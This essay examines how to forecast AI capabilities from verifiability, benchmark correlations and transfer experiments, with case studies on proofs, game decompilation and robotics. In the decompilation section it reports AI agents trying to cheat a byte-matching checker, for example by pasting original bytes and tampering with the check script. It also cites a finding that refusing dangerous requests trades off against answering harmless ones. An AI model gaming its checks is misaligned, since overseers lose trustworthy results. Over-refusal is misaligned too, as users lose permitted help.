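Much of AI's recent success depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy compared this to practice. The environment has to be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so the attempts can be scored. He called verifiability, which is how easily and reliably an answer can be checked, especially by a machine, the "most predictive feature" of which jobs AI will do well.

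In Bartha's terms, this is the connection inside the first domain, and the following questions ask whether it could hold in the second:

1. Can a machine check an answer cheaply and reliably? If not, there is nothing to base a reward on.
2. Does passing the check amount to reaching the goal? If the check covers only part of what people want, training will improve only that part.
3. Are there plenty of problems to practise on, or a simulator that behaves like the real thing?
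4. Is a failed attempt cheap?
5. Do people judge the system by its best attempt, its average or its worst?

Two domains can differ in how much failed attempts matter. If a model finds a proof in only 1% of its attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts, and the checker will pick it out. A robot that succeeds at its job 99% of the time will still fail about three times a day if it does the job 300 times a day.

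### How much depends on checking

Wei turned the first of these questions into a general principle, verifier's law (also called the verifier's rule). He argued that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He listed five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the answer, and the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. When all five hold, a neural network can take many learning steps and get a lot of information from each. Wei thought this was why progress had been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

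His evidence was that answers to most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI had solved most of those benchmarks. He also pointed to AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side length one.

The benchmark evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with the easy-to-check ones. Wei remarked that a benchmark whose answers are hard to check would struggle to become popular. If AI had improved just as fast on both kinds of task, the record of popular benchmarks would look much the same. Wei's forecast that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years" is also hard to test, because if such a problem is still open in 2030, a defender can say that it never had a solution of the required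 kind. A fairer test would use problems that people have already solved and kept out of the models' training data.

Wei also noted that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but with a thorough set of tests a machine can check any number of programs. So a forecaster has to ask whether a checker for the second domain exists now and, if not, whether anyone is likely to build one during the lag.

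Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, underestimated how much it matters whether a task is easy to check. His *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and need no new ideas, to be about four times as long as on METR's own tasks. By March 2026 he put it at about 20 times as long and thought that more than 100 times was plausible.

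His explanation is that checking helps in two ways. Developers can train a model on tasks they can check, and a model can keep correcting its work if it can check it. For example, the AI writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats, so one bad decision rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is much larger. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, makes the same distinction by contrasting a coding task that comes with its own tests and a competition mathematics problem that only someone with the answer key can mark. The question about checking should therefore cover the job as well as the training.

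Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people between three and thirty years of work. He wrote one to two hours' worth of guidance and occasionally told the AI to keep going. It completed what he judged to be three to twelve months of useful work on each. One of the programs came close to a sizeable commercial product or beat it in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

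This is better evidence than Wei's, because Greenblatt compared kinds of task and admitted that he had underestimated the difference. But he did not say what the projects were, so nobody can repeat them, and the human working times are his own estimates. He estimated the time horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years, and thought it was much shorter at 90% reliability. He also found AI weaker where progress depends on having a clever idea or judging which of several reasonable options is best.

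### Three domains compared with mathematical proof

Mathematical proof is a good first domain for testing the questions because AI's success there is recent and large. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that in November two organisations confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had found with Claude and released as computer code. Proof assistants, programs such as Lean and Rocq, check this kind of code and accept a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

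The table answers the five questions for proof and for three domains that someone might expect to follow it.

| Question | Mathematical proof | Proofs about software | Rebuilding a game's source code | Household or factory robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, reliable check? | Yes, a proof assistant | Yes, the same proof assistants | Yes, comparison with the original program | Sometimes in a factory, seldom in a home |
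| Does passing mean success? | Yes, if the theorem is stated correctly | Only for the properties someone has written down | For the program's behaviour, but not for the quality of the code | Seldom |
| Plenty of problems or a faithful simulator? | Yes | Yes, existing software | Yes, every function in every old game | Simulators leave out much of the real world |
| Cheap failures? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they take time and can break things |
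| Best, average or worst attempt? | Best | Best | Best, function by function | Average at least, and worst where people could get hurt |
| Should the method carry over? | | Yes, for stated properties | Yes | Slowly, and in parts |

### Proofs about software

A proof about software shows that a program has some property, such as never crashing, for every input of a given kind. The positive analogy with mathematics is very strong, because people write both kinds of proof in the same tools. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates two landmarks in one such tool, Rocq, to 2005: a checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which is a result about colouring maps, and CompCert, a program that translates code written in C and comes with a proof that it does so correctly.

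In October 2026, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, typically about 600,000 each, and that Rocq checked them, so nobody had to read them all. Where Claude found a bug, it could repair the program and prove the repaired version correct. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes, which helps explain why years of ordinary testing had missed it.

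Verifying software differs from proving theorems in how hard it is to state what should be proved. Someone has to write the specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Their point is sound, though their company sells verification services and so has an interest in making it. Mathematicians have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that when the proof came out, experts still had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly. But the Riemann hypothesis is one statement that mathematicians have studied since 1859, whereas a program's developers may never have written down its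 intended behaviour.

Anthropic avoided most of this by choosing a property that needs little specification. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned those tests into mathematical statements and proved that 239 entry points (places where a test feeds data into a library) would not crash. This does not show that the libraries produce correct output. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees hold for inputs under 64 megabytes and for a simplified model of the computer.

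A separate Anthropic experiment measured how much a missing specification reduces a model's ability to find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where a program breaks a rule it should follow. In some trials the model had to infer the rule from the code, and in others the researchers supplied it. When the model reasoned informally about whether the code was correct, it found eight bugs without the rule and all 21 with it. When it reviewed the code as a human programmer might, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it. Part of this gain must come from the hint, since being told which rule a program breaks also tells the model where to look. Even so, the model could reason well enough to find every bug, and most of its failures came from not knowing what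 to prove.

That obstacle is shrinking. On the same bugs, without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one by code review, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models remembered most of the older bugs from their training data, which inflates their scores. But on the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models still found none, one and five respectively. A forecaster who treated the missing specification as a permanent barrier would make the mistake Erdil described of assuming that future AI will have the same gaps as today's.

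### Rebuilding the source code of games

A video game reaches its players as machine code, and the company usually keeps the readable source code. Decompilation reconstructs source code from the finished program. In matching decompilation, the strictest form, the new source code must produce the same machine code as the original, byte for byte. Volunteers used to need years for a game of moderate size. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decomp.dev, the site where volunteers tracked their progress, announced on 15 October 2026 that it was closing. The site's administrator wrote that AI had broken the community side of the work.

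Rebuilding a game and proving a theorem are similar in structure, though the tasks look very different. In both, an AI agent proposes something, a machine accepts or rejects it, and the agent can easily try again. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) calls the original program an "answer key" that agents can check their work against for hours without supervision.

One project shows what happens with the check and without it. In 2026 the programmer Maurice Heumann and several helpers had AI agents rebuild a well-known first-person shooter. During the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started up, showed its menu and loaded maps. But Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, reports that the code was very readable but wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and left out some of the original. The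 reviewing agent accepted this, partly because the other agents' code comments gave plausible reasons for the changes.

Heumann's team then wrote a script that compiled each rebuilt function with the original game's compiler and compared the result with the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the agents eventually rebuilt 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original. The agents also tried to cheat. ITHome's *3 个月、超 5000 亿词元* lists the countermeasures, which included a ban on pasting the original bytes into the source code and an automatic test for changes to the checking script. With the strict check in place, cheaper models could do accurate work. So a check has to withstand an agent that is trying to pass it by any means, which is harder than being fast and usually right.

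The first month and the later months had the same game, the same sort of agents and the same kind of code. The main difference was whether a machine could check that an answer was right. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the team also went from four agents to as many as 17 and had learned from its mistakes. It is still good evidence that the check mattered, since the team had mistaken wrong code for good code without it.

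The wider boom in decompilation had other causes too. TechSpot points out that volunteers had already worked for five or six years on many of the games in the news, and that the tools had improved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, decomp.dev's administrator noticed early in 2026 that new models knew the community's tools without being told about them, and concluded that companies were training models on matching decompilation. If so, the companies used the same training method for proofs and for decompilation, and skill at one did not turn into skill at the other. The questions are about whether a training method will work in the second domain. Even if the answer is yes, a model trained only in the first domain may not do well in the second.

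The check also doesn't show whether people can read and maintain the code. Source code can match byte for byte and still not be something a human programmer would have written.

### Robots in homes and factories

With robots, most of the answers change. A machine can often tell whether a part has clicked into place, but it would struggle to judge whether a kitchen is tidy in the way its owner likes. Attempts also take longer. If each one takes 30 seconds, a million attempts will take one robot 347 days, or a thousand robots a little over eight hours, assuming none of them breaks. A company with enough money can therefore make up part of the difference by buying more robots. A simulator can provide millions of attempts more cheaply, but skills learned there may fail in the real world, as with Fan's "blind gymnast".

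The hardest difference to remove is in how people judge success. A proof needs only one good attempt, but a robot that drops one plate in a hundred is no use in a restaurant. A robot that falls on a child even once may be taken off the market.

Progress in proof could still matter for robots. A robot's job has parts, and we can ask the questions about each one. Planning the order of assembly is quite similar to proof, because software can test a plan against the rules of the product. Controlling fingers that have to feel for a loose thread is much less similar. Anthropic's robotics tests fit this division, since language models did better at supervising a trained controller than at controlling the joints directly. On this view, AI should master factory work before housework, because a factory can fix the position of the parts, add sensors to check each step and keep people out of the way.

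But a bad score doesn't rule out success. Driving is a physical task with harmful failures and rare, dangerous situations, yet Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo achieved this because human safety drivers could take over while the system was learning, and because roads provide many miles of practice. The cars' recent problems have come from closed lanes and police officers' hand signals, which are rare situations with no simple rule for what counts as right.

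### Does the checklist predict, or only explain?

It is easy to pick questions that fit known successes. The comparisons with software proofs and game decompilation have this defect, because AI had done well at both before anyone filled in the table. Forecasts made before the results were known are better evidence, and a few exist.

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, go mainstream. He argued that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up when writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject the result and force it to try again. Ten months later Claude had finished its proofs that the 123 libraries would not crash. This supports his reasoning, but not yet the whole forecast. An AI company produced those proofs with a partner that specialises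 in verification, which is still some way from ordinary developers proving things about their own code.

An expert at Galois, a company that works on formal methods, tried Claude Code soon after Anthropic released it. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the expert found it "pretty good" at proofs in tools such as Lean, which was "very surprising". The expert knew proof checkers well but had not expected AI to be good at using them so soon. Greenblatt did expect faster progress on checkable tasks, but was wrong about the size of the gap by a factor of five. So the questions seem to help predict the direction, but not how long the lag will be.

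Another of Greenblatt's forecasts has held up well. In the spring of 2026 he wrote that AI seemed especially good at making drop-in replacements for existing software, where the copy can be checked against the original. By October hobbyists were rebuilding games, and there were mostly working copies of Adobe's and Microsoft's programs. But he had already seen AI do such things in his own tests, so the forecast partly described what AI could already do.

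A proper test would need ratings made in advance. Suppose that at the end of 2026, people who know the tasks but have no stake in the result choose 40 tasks that AI can't yet do and that take skilled people about equally long. Of these, 20 score well on the five questions and 20 score badly. Someone who trusts the questions expects AI to manage 60% of the well-scoring tasks and 20% of the others by the end of 2028. A sceptic thinks the questions are irrelevant and expects 40% of each. If AI then manages 12 of the well-scoring tasks and 4 of the others, that result is about 32 times as probable on the believer's view as on the sceptic's. If it manages 8 of each, the result is about 41 times as probable on the sceptic's view, and the believer should mostly stop trusting the questions. If it manages 10 and 6, the result barely favours either view.

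These Bayes factors are too large because the tasks are not independent. One new model may solve ten of them in a week. The ratings would also have to stay fixed from the first day. Otherwise, whenever AI unexpectedly mastered a task with a poor rating, a defender could say that somebody must have built a checker for it since.

Even if AI clearly did better on the tasks that score well than on the others, we still wouldn't know why. Companies spend more on training where they can measure the results, so AI might do better on checkable tasks simply because companies try harder at them. The reason hardly matters to a forecaster who only wants to know what will happen next, as long as companies keep behaving the same way, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend money on a domain that scores badly.

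All five questions in the checklist assume that a model has to practise in the second domain, or in something very like it. The checklist would be undermined more deeply if training on proofs and programs also made a model much better at jobs with no checker, such as running a charity or choosing which experiment to do next, because the lack of a checker there would then matter much less. Greenblatt guessed in early 2026 that good judgement did not carry over well from one domain to another, and this is the assumption in the checklist that most needs testing.

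## Testing the link on the scores of existing models

A forecaster can work through the five questions about checking and practice before any AI system has attempted the second task. Often, though, some models have already attempted it, or an easier version of it, and their scores are public. If the first capability (A) brings the second (B), models that are good at A should tend to be good at B, which anyone can check with a spreadsheet. This correlation nearly always appears, even between abilities that nobody thinks are linked, so the check needs some care.

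### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI has calculated Spearman's rank correlation, the measure used in Bakshi's predictions, between the benchmarks it tracks. The median was 0.73 for all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

The typical pair of benchmarks from different categories has a correlation of almost 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 between coding and mathematics scores is therefore roughly what most other pairs would show, so it is weak evidence that skill at coding brings skill at mathematics. The same problem affects tests meant to show that there is no link. Bakshi would have given up the claim that there is no link if the correlation were above 0.7, a threshold that the typical pair nearly reaches.

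Some of these figures may also rest on very few models, since Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Because scores on different benchmarks are so strongly correlated, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most models have been tested on only some of them. Epoch AI uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate which benchmarks are harder, and a model gets a higher index if it does well on the harder ones. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(s × (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability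 equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Epoch AI gives each model only one C, which assumes that a single general ability underlies all the scores. This assumption fits the scores fairly well. The median correlation between the index and a benchmark is 0.90, though it is this high partly because the benchmarks go into the index. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a new benchmark on which models make forecasts about simulated worlds, provides a fairer check. Across 31 models, the correlation between the index and the accuracy of the shortest-range forecasts was 0.63.

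However, the index has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase as a rise from 85 to 100. So a forecast that B will arrive "ten index points after A" would depend on how Epoch AI built the scale.

### Newer models are better at almost everything

The main reason to distrust these correlations, which Epoch AI itself gives, is that general ability rises with release date and with the computation used in training, so two benchmarks that both cover a wide range of dates will tend to agree. METR's time-horizon scores run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary across a primary school because older children are taller and know more words.

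Suppose a company releases five models at equal intervals, and they get the following made-up scores on a benchmark for A and a benchmark for B. Each benchmark's trend is the straight line that best fits its scores over time.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Trend for A | Trend for B | A minus trend | B minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 24 | 30 | 20 | +2 | +4 |
| 2 | 36 | 28 | 40 | 30 | −4 | −2 |
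| 3 | 50 | 36 | 50 | 40 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 64 | 48 | 60 | 50 | +4 | −2 |
| 5 | 68 | 64 | 70 | 60 | −2 | +4 |

The correlation between the scores is 0.95, and the two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. But both scores rise by an average of ten points with each release. Date adjustment subtracts this trend, leaving only the last two columns. The correlation between those columns is exactly 0, because multiplying them row by row gives 8, 8, 0, −8 and −8, which sum to 0. A model that did better on A than expected for its release date was no more likely to do better than expected on B.

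A forecaster can also compare the gains from one model to the next, which were 4, 14, 14 and 4 points on A and 4, 8, 12 and 16 on B. The correlation between the gains on A and B is also 0.

This doesn't rule out a link. With only five models, the true date-adjusted correlation could be anywhere from −0.96 to 0.96, by the usual approximation. Adjusting for date can also hide a real link. If A had risen by exactly ten points with every release, and each extra point on A had caused an extra point on B, A would never have strayed from its trend and the test could not have detected the link.

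The test also compares the two scores of the same model, but a linking claim can include a lag between A and B. In the table, each model's score on B is close to the previous model's score on A: 28 on B follows 32 on A, 36 follows 36, 48 follows 50, and 64 follows 64. If we pair the scores this way and adjust for date, the correlation is 0.91. This is weak evidence, because with only four pairs, chance would produce a value that high about one time in seven. Still, a forecaster whose claim includes a lag should run the test both with and without it.

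### How many abilities do the benchmarks measure?

Psychologists faced a similar problem with intelligence tests, since people who do well on one usually do well on the others. They study this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying scores, called factors, that would explain the correlations between tests. A single factor that explains most of the correlation is called a general factor.

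The general factor is the rival explanation to a linking claim. If it accounts for all the agreement between A and B, then A predicts B only as well as any other good measure of general ability would. If there is a specific link, such as A being a component of B, the two should agree beyond what the general factor explains.

Studies disagree about how many factors underlie AI benchmark scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found one. It attributes such disagreements mainly to the changing set of models and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second of borderline significance, which is high for models that are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. According to *A four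 axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single scale of difficulty fails when humans are included, because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models.

The most careful test on recent models is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data, then took 421 model configurations (each one model at one setting of reasoning effort) and 12 benchmarks from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs every model itself in a single harness. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid work, such as banking procedures or tasks set by professionals. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

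Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. Adjusting for release date cut the factor's share to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points and so reported the prediction as failed. Missing the threshold so narrowly means very little, because the uncertainty interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop. With one configuration per base model, the drop was 24.1 points.

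Zhu adapted the method from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), which adjusted the scores of open models for size instead of date. This adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies seldom publish the size of their newest models, so forecasters usually have to adjust those models' scores for date.

Zhu also tested whether the economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. The standard method is to count the factors larger than random data of the same shape would produce. There was only one, both before and after date adjustment, so there was no separate economic factor. In the three-factor version, the four economic benchmarks shared a factor with a set of hard coding tasks and a general-knowledge test that penalises made-up answers.

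This supports linking claims that rest on a shared general ability. A model that does unusually well on exams for its release date will probably also do unusually well on tests that imitate office work. The same evidence gives much less support to claims that one particular skill depends mainly on another.

The general factor also allows exceptions. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from an older public leaderboard and described their scores with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It found that larger models do better overall, but that gains with size on one benchmark can accompany worse performance on another. It also notes that many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, the problem that Bakshi's rule of comparing families is meant to reduce.

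### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Counting factors is a blunt way to look for a link, because a real but modest one may be too small to form a factor. Zhu therefore also used leave-one-benchmark-out prediction. For each economic benchmark, the procedure was:

1. Set that benchmark aside and keep the other eleven.
2. Divide the models into five groups and use four of them to learn how the eleven scores predict the missing one.
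3. Predict the missing score for the models in the fifth group, compare it with the real one, and repeat until each group has had its turn.

Zhu gave the prediction different amounts of information, with these results:

| Information used | Share of the variation in economic scores explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale only | 46% |
| The average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors drawn from the other eleven | 81% |
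| Three factors and other facts about the model | 80% |

The average of the other benchmarks was already a very good predictor. Using three factors instead reduced the squared error by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. Zhu found this small improvement with two kinds of linear regression, but with two methods built from decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result is more believable, because the tree methods predicted less well even from the average and 96 models are few for them to learn from. Still, the improvement is weak support for a forecast because it reverses with the tree methods.

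The test also doesn't show how well exams alone would predict performance on paid work, because when Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu notes that holding out all four together would be a sharper test.

Prediction errors for individual models can be as useful as the averages. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were among the models that scored well below theirs. A forecaster who believes that capability A brings capability B should look at such exceptions first and ask what those models have in common.

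Zhu's test can be applied to a linking claim with a small change. The forecaster predicts B from a general index that leaves out A, then adds A and checks whether the predictions improve. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did something very similar for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 open models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks that also depend on unstated knowledge, such as working out what a character wrongly believes. They used three more benchmarks, on grammar, science and mathematics, as controls.

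The commonsense scores correlated clearly with performance on only a few of the eight tasks, and for one task several of the correlations were negative. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on the three other benchmarks, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. With so many controls and only 23 models, the test could easily have missed a real link, and some of the estimated correlations were still large.

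They also predicted each family of models from the other five. On the task about false beliefs, the controls alone did worse than guessing the average for every model, but adding the commonsense scores raised the share of variation explained to 48%. On a task about physical events, adding them raised the share from 4% to 45%. The scores did not help predict how well models recognise sarcasm or what a speaker feels. So the commonsense benchmarks help predict some other tasks, but it would have been hard to guess which. Benchmarks and tasks on the same subject, such as social situations, correlated less strongly overall than benchmarks and tasks on different subjects.

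The correlation can also depend on the wording of the questions. WinoGrande, one of the four benchmarks, consists of Winograd schemas. Its correlation with the false-belief task was 0.88, but this fell to 0.35 for a version with the same puzzles in different words.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their names say

Testing a linking claim on benchmark scores assumes that the benchmark for A measures A and the benchmark for B measures B. Social scientists check this by seeing whether tests of the same thing agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity).

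Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the analysis. The capability benchmarks, such as those for reasoning and knowledge, passed the first check but mostly failed the second. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, and only the summarisation benchmarks were distinct from the rest. A forecaster who finds that reasoning scores predict knowledge scores may therefore be comparing two measures of the same thing.

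When Desai and colleagues analyzed why some pairs of benchmarks agree more than others, a shared format counted for about twice as much as a shared concept. The strongest divide was between benchmarks on which another AI model grades free-form answers and all the rest. If the benchmarks for A and B are both multiple choice, part of their correlation may come from some models being good at multiple choice.

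Some benchmarks may also be mislabeled. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias. Someone who saw BBQ and reasoning scores rise together might conclude that better reasoning makes models less biased, when both scores largely reflect reasoning.

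The study also found a clear negative link between refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. A company that pushes hard on one kind of good behaviour may therefore lose some of another, at least with the training methods used for these models.

Desai and colleagues got similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so their findings do not come only from comparing old models with new ones. They did not remove the general factor, but they suggest doing so as a next step. Some concepts that look identical in their data might prove distinct once general ability is accounted for.

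### Forecasts made from past scores

Tests on past models help a forecaster only if the patterns in their scores continue in later models. In an early study, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Vance (2022) asked whether tasks that improved a lot between a small model and a medium one also improved a lot between the medium model and a large one. Using the published results of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, Vance found almost no relation. In one comparison, the first gain explained 4% of the variation in the second.

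Readers objected that many of the tasks have few questions, so the scores are noisy. Vance replied that noise alone would give a negative correlation, because a lucky score for the medium model makes the first gain look larger and the second smaller. Others answered that a little real predictability could cancel out this effect. One reader suggested another explanation, that scores on each task might stay flat, rise quickly at some model size and then level off. Gopher had 40 times as many parameters as the medium model in Vance's comparison, so a task's whole rise could happen between those two sizes, and the earlier gain would not help predict it.

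Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* used more models than earlier studies and attributes their negative findings to the small number of models. It reports that performance is significantly, though imperfectly, predictable from the scale of training, but only once models have started to make progress on the task. This is a reason to test a linking claim on the actual scores of many models, and to give little weight to a single impressive jump on A.

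In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made forecasts that we can now check. They used a straight line to predict the best model's Elo rating on a given date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. When the researchers tested this method on past data, fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for predictions made directly from the release date.

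They made forecasts for January 2026 on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench is METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems, on which human experts score 1. For the first two, they made one forecast for models with simple tools and another for models with the best tools available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems with their simple tools but 62% with the best public ones.

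Epoch AI reports the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey by AI Digest.

| Benchmark | Forecast with simple tools | Forecast with best tools | Median survey forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

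(The introduction to the paper gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified.) The real score of 80.9% fell between the two forecasts, but the gap between them is so wide that most plausible results would have. The best score should be compared with the best-tools forecast, which was about 6 points too high. On Cybench the same kind of forecast was 16 points too low. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected a model to match human experts around December 2026, and one did so about a year earlier, although its score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they fitted them mostly to models from before reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

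That is a respectable record for such a simple method, which did about as well as the survey on two of the three benchmarks. But popularity with chat users and skill at repairing software both rise as models improve, so a forecast that uses Elo as an intermediate step can succeed even if one doesn't cause the other.

### A procedure for testing a linking claim

A forecaster can combine these methods as follows:

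1. Choose at least two benchmarks for A and two for B, from different developers and with different formats. Check that the two for A agree with each other, and likewise the two for B. If every model scores zero on B, use an easier version of it.
2. Take scores from a tester who runs all the models in the same way. Keep one configuration per base model, and count how many families there are as well as how many models.
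3. Compare the correlation between A and B with the correlations between B and several benchmarks that should have nothing to do with it. If they are about as high, the result says nothing special about A.
4. Adjust for release date, and for size or training computation where companies have published them. Repeat the test with the lag in the claim, and report the uncertainty.
5. Predict B for each model family from the others, first with a general index that leaves out A and then with A added. Decide beforehand how large an improvement would count as support.
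6. Use the result to write down forecasts for the next few models, and score them when the models come out.

Suppose someone tests whether skill at repairing software implies skill at hacking. Software repair scores correlate with hacking scores at 0.8, but knowledge quiz scores correlate with them at 0.75. After adjusting for release date, the correlations are 0.5 and 0.2, and adding the software score reduces the error in predicting hacking scores for unseen model families by a fifth. That would be quite good evidence that software skill helps predict hacking skill in a way that general ability doesn't. If the adjusted correlations were both 0.3 and the software score didn't improve the predictions, the forecaster could still expect both skills to rise, but would have no reason to watch software scores in particular.

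Even with a good result, benchmark scores may be a poor guide to the real world. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast most of the benchmarks well, but their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Correlation among past models also does not establish that improving A will improve B. Companies have usually improved many abilities at once, with more computation, better data and training on whatever they can measure, so the scores include few cases in which someone improved A alone. Leaderboards also leave out nearly all specialised systems, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person but cannot write a sentence. If such systems were common on leaderboards, skill at chess would be a much worse guide to other abilities.

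Finding out what happens when training deliberately changes A requires an experiment. A company needs to know this when deciding whether to train on A in the hope of getting B, and so does a regulator worried that a model trained hard on A will acquire B as a side effect.

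## Testing the link by training on one task and measuring another

An experiment in which researchers deliberately improve one ability can show causation, unlike a correlation between the scores of finished models. If they train a model only on mathematics and its programming also improves, the training must have caused the improvement. They call this gain transfer.

### Designing the experiment

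Suppose the claim is that skill at mathematics brings skill at programming. A good experiment has six parts:

1. Start with one base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and record its scores on every test.
2. Train a copy on mathematics only, after checking that the problems don't also teach programming.
3. Train other copies on the same problems by different methods, such as reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers.
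4. Test every copy on near tasks, such as other mathematics exams, and on far ones, such as programming and conversation. Count losses as well as gains.
5. Train another copy on programming itself, to find out how much the model could have improved there.
6. Train one more copy on something unrelated, such as logic puzzles. If its programming improves as much, the gain doesn't come from mathematics in particular.

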